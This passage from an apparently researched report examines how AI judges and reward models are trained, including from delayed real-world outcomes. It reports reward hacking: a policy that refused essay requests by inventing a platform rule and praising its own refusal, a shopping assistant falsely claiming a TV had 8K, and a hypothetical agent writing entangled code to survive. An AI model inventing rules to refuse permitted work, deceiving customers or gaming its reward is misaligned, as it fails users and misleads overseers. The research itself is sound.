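
On MathVista, the two angles added up to about 79°. For one of the combinations on MMMU, they were roughly 68° and 72°, a total of 140°. The rule is inconclusive above 90°, so Lin directly measured the angle between the verifier's push and the helpful direction on new questions. It was about 97°, so training on the verifier's labels pushed the policy slightly the wrong way. Keeping only the answers the verifier was confident about reduced the angle to about 77°.

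Lin's experiment shows that a verifier's success on one benchmark is poor evidence of how well it will do on another, even when both have answer keys. It does not show that training a judge on one subject makes it worse on another, because the verifiers were general-purpose models that nobody had trained on MathVista. Calculating the angles requires correct answers for both sets of questions, so a developer can't use the method to detect problems on a new task that has none.

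### Harder questions

Developers also hope that a judge trained on problems people can solve will work on problems people can't. They can partly test this by keeping the hardest problems with known solutions out of training and using them only to audit the judge.

Two findings suggest that some of the skill would be lost on uncheckable questions. Zhou's most effective safeguard, making the judge commit to its own answer first, worked when the judge could solve the problem but backfired when it mostly couldn't. Judges also became less accurate when judging newer, stronger models' answers to the same kind of question.

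More argument may make up for some of this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton repeated their mathematics debates with a weakened judge, to test debate when the judge can't solve the problems. With a solution and one critique, the weakened judge's verdicts matched the truth much less well than the standard judge's. When Alice could also reply to the critique, the policy became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply. The weakened judge's verdicts still got worse during training, about as fast as the standard judge's but from a lower starting point. Neither judge had trained on easier problems, so the improvement came from the extra turn and not from skill carried over.

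### From correctness to quality

The hardest transfer is from judging whether an answer is right to judging whether it is good. A judge trained on mathematics gets no labels for whether a poem is moving or a letter is tactful.

Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, relies on this kind of carry-over. The same model acts as policy and critic. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot taught it to judge using collections of preferences, some public and some its own. Training then combined two kinds of task:

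- On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the model writes several answers. As critic, it compares them in pairs against written criteria, including general values for an assistant, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and points that human annotators wrote for particular instructions. The comparisons provide the policy's reward.
- On tasks with automatic checks, the results for the policy's latest answers keep updating the critic.

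Kimi's announcement describes this as "using verifiable rewards to improve the estimation of non-verifiable rewards". In this report's terms, the critic is a co-trained judge with an anchor on the checkable tasks and none on the others. The design can plausibly remove flaws that appear in both kinds of task. Suppose the policy opens every answer with praise for its own thoroughness. In mathematics, this opening appears on right and wrong answers alike, so the critic learns from the labels to ignore it, and may then ignore it in essays too. But if the policy fills only its essays with borrowed metaphors, the mathematics labels won't correct a critic that scores them highly.

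The announcement does not compare Kimi K2 with a version whose critic did not receive these updates. The model's strong results therefore can't show how much the updates contributed, or whether the critic became a better judge of writing. The critic also started with preference data, so it did not have to learn how to judge quality from mathematics. At best, the checkable tasks made its existing judgment more reliable.

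Some evidence from policies suggests that correctness labels leave out much of what makes an open-ended answer good. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varies both the prompts a policy trains on and the source of its reward. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with an answer check. But gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and with a correctness check they levelled off regardless of the prompts. These results are about policies, and a judge might learn differently.

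Combining the two sources of reward can also fail. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports that a mixture of 70% judged prompts and 30% automatically checked ones failed. The proportions after filtering are what matter, and they may differ from the ones the developers chose. If filtering removed half of the checked prompts and none of the judged ones, the checked share would fall from 30% to about 18%.

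### Policies that learned to refuse

Developers could train a judge directly on open-ended work, using a stronger model's scores as labels, instead of relying on skill carried over from mathematics. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, was the reference judge and scored answers to general prompts from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores. Liu and colleagues then froze these smaller judges, trained policies against them for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

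Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned by imitating the reference judge's own reasoning before reinforcement learning. In that second stage, a judge earned

1 − (its score − reference score)² / 81

so being three points off still earned 0.89. One group of reasoning judges skipped the imitation and had only this reward to learn from. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

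| Judge | Parameters | Agreement | Policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores immediately | 14 billion | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| Scores immediately, using the reference judge's criteria | 14 billion | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasons, trained by reward only | 8 billion | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Reasons, after imitation | 8 billion | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| Reasons, after imitation | 4 billion | 85.9 | Keeps rising |

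Agreement did not predict which judges would be useful for training. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training with the one that had the lowest produced policies that the reference judge rated very highly.

Liu and colleagues then read those policies' answers. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to succeed, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B replied that the platform's rules forbade it to write essays. It then added an end-of-response line, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule banning exactly what the user had asked for. It used this strategy consistently across the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected.

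Other judges also rated the refusals highly. GPT-4.1, the judge for the widely used benchmark Arena-Hard, picked this policy's answers over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on creative-writing prompts. This ranked the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refused to write, above Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from two other base models scored lower on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to describe the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

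Imitation may explain why the reference judge's ratings of some policies kept rising. A small judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning probably also copies its blind spots, so whatever fools one will fool the other. Judges trained in other ways had different weaknesses, which the reference judge could detect.

This study does not test whether judging skill carries over from checkable tasks, because none of its labels came from known answers. It still gives reason for caution, because the reference judge gave high marks to a refusal despite performing strongly on reasoning problems, many of which have definite answers.

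### Why quality is hard to measure

Researchers can test a judge on another subject or on harder questions by using an answer key. Essay quality has no answer key, so they have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of another judge or of people. Those verdicts can also be wrong, so neither agreement nor disagreement proves whether the judge is right.

Measuring a judge's agreement with a reference judge can also favour the worse judge, as it did in the thousand-answer example. A judge that shares all of the reference judge's mistakes agrees with it on every pair of essays, while a more accurate judge with different mistakes does not. The same problem affects J-Zero's gains on open-ended tasks, because other language models did the grading.

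Human raters are less likely to share a language model's blind spots, and they would not mistake a refusal for an essay. But they also reward fluency and flattery, and they often disagree about which of two good answers is better. If a judge trained on mathematics matches human preferences 70% of the time, the other 30% includes both the judge's errors and the raters' errors.

Even this comparison is often missing. The developers of the model for Indian languages measured their judge only against labels from other models, not against the preferences of people who speak those languages. After training against the judge, the policy put its short answers into full sentences, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. It then scored lower on benchmarks that count overlapping words. The answer was mostly still there when the question and the source text were in the same language, but it was sometimes lost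 in tasks that crossed languages. A lower score could therefore mean a wrong answer or merely a more conversational one, and the developers could not tell which from the judge or the benchmark.

Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by planting faults. They could take a good essay, insert a contradiction or a false quotation, and see whether a judge trained on mathematics prefers the original. They would know the original is better because the two versions differ only in the planted fault. But this tests only for faults that somebody thought to plant, and Liu and colleagues learned about the invented policies only by reading the answers.

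## Judges trained on real-world outcomes that arrive later

Many claims that a judge might have to score can be checked only later, such as whether a bill will pass next spring, an experiment will work, another laboratory will replicate a finding, or a change to a program will still be in use next year. The outcome then supplies ground truth, much as an instant program check does, and can show that even a confident judge was wrong. But the label arrives late, and it may not measure quite what the claim was about. For example, a code change can survive because it is good or because people are afraid to modify it.

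Most of the evidence on such labels comes from language models that learn to forecast.

### The Brier score

A forecaster gives a probability p that an event will happen. Once the event is settled, y is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average |
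|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the lowest average score, so training a model to minimise the score does not reward exaggeration. A reward of 1 for picking the right side and 0 otherwise lacks this property, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

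### Training on questions that events have settled

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. For each question they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. They began with 10,000 market questions and later added 100,000 that a language model had written from news articles.

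All of these events had already happened, so the main danger was that the model might see the answer. They took several precautions:

- The model met each training question once, in chronological order. Repeated passes taught it what had happened instead of how to forecast.
- Every forecast in the test was dated after the last training question had been settled.
- Questions without a fixed end date can give the answer away, because a question such as "Will X happen before Y?" enters the data only once one of the two has happened. The test included only questions due to close before the data was collected.
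- Another model, OpenAI's o3, looked for headlines that contained later information, and the researchers dropped those questions from the test.

The table gives results on 1,265 test questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
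| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably much larger, but the market was still far more accurate than either.

The reward alone did not guarantee calibrated probabilities. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare several answers to the same question and divide their rewards by the spread of those rewards. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model's forecasts are 8% and 12%. If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast scores better by 0.008. If it does happen, the higher forecast scores better by 0.072, nine times as much. The event is nine times as likely not to happen, so the two pulls balance at 10%. Dividing by the spread makes both pulls equally strong, so the more common outcome moves the forecast towards zero. With this division,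 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

### Learning what to read as well as what to predict

The researchers chose the headlines in that experiment. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, to find its own evidence. It searches a dated news archive, reads articles and then gives a probability for each possible outcome. It forecasts the same event on several dates, each time with access only to articles published by then, and every forecast is scored against the eventual outcome. The training events all happened after the model's public release, so it could not have memorised them.

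The test used 230 events from March to May 2026. Many had more than two possible outcomes, so this Brier score adds up the squared errors over each event's outcomes. It runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores above.

| Forecaster | Most likely outcome correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all outcomes | 22.9% | 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 |
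| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.0% | 0.624 |

On a second benchmark, FutureX, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave the articles it had collected to other models. GPT-5.6 Terra's Brier score was 0.612 with those articles and 0.623 with the untrained model's, so the trained model had become slightly better at finding evidence. It improved more at using evidence, since the trained version of GLM scored about 0.06 better than the untrained version when both read the same articles.

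It still did worse than the crowd. Based on its average log score, it typically assigned the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

Other projects report similar gains. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, training on about 10,000 settled questions brought an open model level with the best general-purpose ones. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five reward formulas that all favour honest forecasts, using questions that took 7 to 90 days to settle. Training on the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 and halved its calibration error. Training on the logarithmic score gave slightly better calibration.

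### From forecaster to judge

These projects train forecasters, not judges. The forecaster is the policy, and events determine its reward. To become a judge, it would have to score another model's claims, and that model would have to train on the scores before the events happened.

Journalists and market users wrote most of the forecasting questions or the news behind them, and none of them was trying to get a high probability from the forecaster. But a policy trained with the forecaster as its judge would be rewarded for getting high probabilities. It could learn to describe a plan that will fail in the style of plans that succeeded. It could also earn high scores with claims so safe that they are useless, such as that prices will be higher in ten years. Developers can avoid the second problem by having the judge compare rival answers to the same question.

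Taking labels from real-world outcomes would still be an advantage. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, point out that a model judge usually re-examines the same information the policy had, so its rewards can pass on the judge's biases and limitations. In their system, a frozen language model reads later news to decide whether each event happened, without seeing the forecasts. It can misread an article, but a forecaster can't influence that mistake. With this training, a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179.

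### Judging research ideas by their results

Research proposals are a natural test because a proposal alone gives a judge little evidence. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) found that a text-only judge often can't distinguish an idea someone has carried out from an untested one.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. They labeled the method that won on more benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and had it search earlier papers before predicting the winner. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was newer than the model's training data. They counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the two methods swapped places.

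Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77%. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority verdict of five experts. The difference is seven pairs, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The system also reached 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects, which are a better test because published papers mostly report methods that worked. A judge could do well on published pairs by learning to spot which method the paper was promoting, although Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy did not depend much on whether the newer idea had won.

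In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) labelled 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5. The main test covered the same years as the training data, so it measured judgment of unfamiliar ideas more than of future ones. When they used only reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, it exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete. It needed training on worked examples before the reinforcement learning, and with both it scored 71.4%.

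Success at predicting AI experiments may not extend to other sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), leading models without special training correctly predicted 14–26% of natural science results, and experts about 20%.

None of these judges trained a policy. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge to train one in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, with citations as the late outcome. They trained the judge on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to pick the paper that later received more citations. Their most accurate judge improved from 69.7% to 82.7% accuracy, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers published after the training period. They then used the judge as a reward model. A policy read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

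Other language models preferred the trained policy's ideas to the untrained policy's. But nobody carried out the ideas or waited for citations, so real outcomes were used to train the judge but not to test what the policy learned from it. Citations are also weak evidence of a paper's quality. They don't depend on the judge, but they reflect what researchers noticed, and a wrong paper on a fashionable topic can be cited many times.

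### Feeding new results back to the judge

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, come closest to keeping a judge up to date with late outcomes. Their policy proposes changes to the way a small language model is trained. Testing one proposal means running the training, which can take about 45 GPU-hours. They calculate that testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement learning run would cost more than $16 million. A judge therefore predicts each proposal's benefit:

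1. The judge, a frozen language model, starts with the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt.
2. The policy writes proposals and trains on the judge's predictions.
3. From time to time, the researchers run the proposals from the current policy that the judge rates highest.
4. They add the measured results to the judge's prompt, and the policy resumes training.

The judge's parameters never change, but each batch of results can change its verdicts. With only the original 100 results, the judge got worse as the policy changed, until it ranked proposals less accurately than chance. With new results, it mostly kept its accuracy. This is good evidence that a judge needs outcomes from the current policy, not just true labels from the past.

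Real experiments on new tasks confirmed that the policy had improved. For one class of language model, its proposals reduced the error measure by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6-sol. Before training, its proposals had made the model worse on average. After training, 39% of them still did, compared with 30% for GPT-6-sol when it could read 300 past results.

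When the outcome is the result of an AI experiment, the wait is only as long as a training run, but each label takes a lot of compute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on about 2,600 experimental records that took more than 171,000 GPU-hours to produce, or roughly 66 GPU-hours each. Adding such records improved a model's ranking of untried experiments.

### Simulated hindsight

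A developer who can't wait for the consequences of an answer can simulate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a shopping assistant. The assistant can see a table of three products and their features, while the customer has to ask. In the usual training, a rater scores the conversation as soon as it ends, so the assistant gets a better score by raising the customer's hopes. It learned, for example, to say that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

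In hindsight simulation, the rater sees a simulated outcome before choosing between two conversations. A simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model describes the outcome, such as a television without 8K. A reward model trains on the rater's choices, and the assistant trains on the reward model's scores. The raters in training were also language models.

Liang and colleagues measured the real benefit to the customer by scoring a purchase that failed the customer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on its price. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but this score fell below zero. Both rose when it was trained on hindsight ratings. The assistant trained with hindsight also did better in a study with human participants.

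Liang and colleagues argue that the method can work even if the simulator is imperfect, because the assistant's claims don't affect what the simulator shows. For example, praising the television's screen doesn't improve the screen in the simulation. This makes the label independent of the answer, but an anchor must also depend on the truth. That was easy in the shop, because a table listed every product's features. But suppose a user asks about a herbal remedy for insomnia that doesn't work, and the simulator reproduces the common belief that it does. The rater reads that the user slept well and rewards the recommendation. More simulations only make the judge more confident, because every simulated user sleeps well, whereas a real trial could show that the remedy doesn't work.

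A simulated outcome therefore resembles the later human verdicts used in market making, since neither label is the actual event. Using simulated outcomes removes the reward for raising false hopes, but it can't correct a mistake that the simulator shares.

### Labels about a policy thirteen versions old

Suppose outcomes take 90 days to arrive and developers update the policy every week. A claim the policy makes on 1 January is settled on 1 April. By then developers have updated the policy about thirteen times, so the judge's newest labels are for claims from a much older version.

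Suppose that in the first week 5% of the policy's claims use a trick that the judge overrates, and that this share doubles with each update, reaching 80% after four. When the first labels arrive in April, only one in twenty is for a claim that uses the trick, although nearly every current claim uses it. The judge doesn't get many labeled examples of the trick until May, after rewarding it for four months. Cooper's frozen judge, which scored mathematics solutions, failed after about 120 training steps, and a policy can complete that many in far less than 90 days.

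Developers could update the policy less often, but waiting for outcomes each time would allow only four updates a year. They could also choose claims that events settle quickly. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects about 500 questions each evening that should be settled by the next evening. The system stores the model's reasoning and forecasts, fills in the rewards a day later and then updates the model. Three small models improved over eight days of this training. But on average the system discarded 35.65% of the questions because slow sources or postponed events left them without a usable answer on time. Han and colleagues name longer delays as an unsolved problem. A judge trained this way would also learn mostly about the next day's temperatures and prices, not about plans whose failures take a year to appear.

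A judge can be trained on market prices, which are available at once and less noisy than a single result, but it then learns what traders believe. The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes training on prices first because it was more stable, then switching to real outcomes because prices introduced limits and biases.

### What it costs to train on the past

The usual remedy for the delay is to train on events that have already been settled but happened after the model's training data ends. The model still has to predict these events, and the answers are available immediately. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) considered waiting for new events too slow, so they had language models write questions from old news.

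This limits developers to the period between the end of the model's training data and the present. Each new base model is trained on more recent news, so the questions used to train its predecessor lose their value. Filtering also discards most of the material. Chandak and colleagues kept 52,183 of about 745,000 draft questions. When they left in questions that gave away their own answers, training made the model worse at forecasting. They took evidence from a fixed news archive because search engines can return articles updated after the event. They also excluded anything from the last month before an event was settled, so the model trained with less information than a real forecaster would have.

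Another drawback of training a judge on past events is that they can't include the consequences of the current policy's proposals, because nobody has acted on those proposals yet. A judge trained only on past events has true labels, but only for claims that other people and older models made. The judge that kept its original 100 experiments had this problem, and it ended up worse than chance.

### Few events and noisy results

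One event often settles many claims. A thousand forecasts about interest rates may all depend on the same few decisions by central banks. Suppose they fall into 20 groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.2 between the outcomes in each group. By the standard formula, they provide about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 93, independent results. The *AlphaBet* model made forecasts at 3,965 combinations of event and date, but these covered only 1,028 events. Although the repeated dates added no new outcomes, the model learned from them how to use evidence at different stages, and they helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

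A single result is also a noisy label. A plan with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten, and a judge that had good reason to approve it is then marked wrong. To distinguish plans that succeed 70% of the time from plans that succeed 60% of the time, the judge needs about 180 results of each kind before the gap in success rates is twice its standard error. Unlike the mistakes that human labellers share, this noise averages out, but only over many events. Chandak and colleagues add that bad reasoning often reaches the right answer to yes-or-no questions by luck, which is one reason they preferred questions with many possible answers.

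Experiments are noisy too. *TasteVal* (2026) measured this by running 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each with different random seeds. The scores varied enough that even a perfect judge could not have predicted the exact score of an individual run.

### Outcomes only for the options somebody chose

Developers usually test the proposals a judge scores highly, so the judge rarely gets outcomes for the rest, just as a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose the judge gives one kind of proposal a score of 0.9 when only 30% succeed, and another kind 0.2 when 60% would succeed. Developers test the first kind, and the failures pull its score down towards 0.3. They never test the second kind, so its score stays at 0.2 and the policy learns to stop writing such proposals.

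The method of Lin and colleagues has this bias by design, since they run only the proposals that the judge rates highest. That is a sensible way to use a small budget to prevent reward hacking, because policies exploit overrated proposals. But it can't reveal good proposals that the judge rates too low. Developers could find those by also testing a small random sample of the rejected proposals. If they test 2% of them, each result should count fifty times in the judge's training to represent the rest. This makes the labels less biased but noisier, and it means spending part of the budget on experiments that the judge predicts will fail.

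### Predictions that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a judge's score for a research project might affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a funder relies on the judge, and better-funded projects succeed more often, so that a project's chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6 × its score. A project that would succeed 20% of the time without support then settles at a score of 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The judge is perfectly calibrated, but 0.3 of that 0.5 is due to its own score.

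If a judge's score influenced the outcome so that the chance of success always equalled the score, outcomes would confirm any score, just as when a judge draws labels from its own probabilities. The outcomes would still be real events, but they could no longer correct the judge. Citations are vulnerable to this feedback. If researchers used a citation judge to decide what to read, papers it scored highly would be cited more, and the judge would then be trained on those citations.

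A policy that can act in the world may also bring about the outcome it is rewarded for. If a coding agent is rewarded for changes that survive for six months, it can write good code or code so entangled with the rest of the codebase that removing it is too much trouble. Both kinds of change get the same label, so somebody has to read the code to tell them apart.
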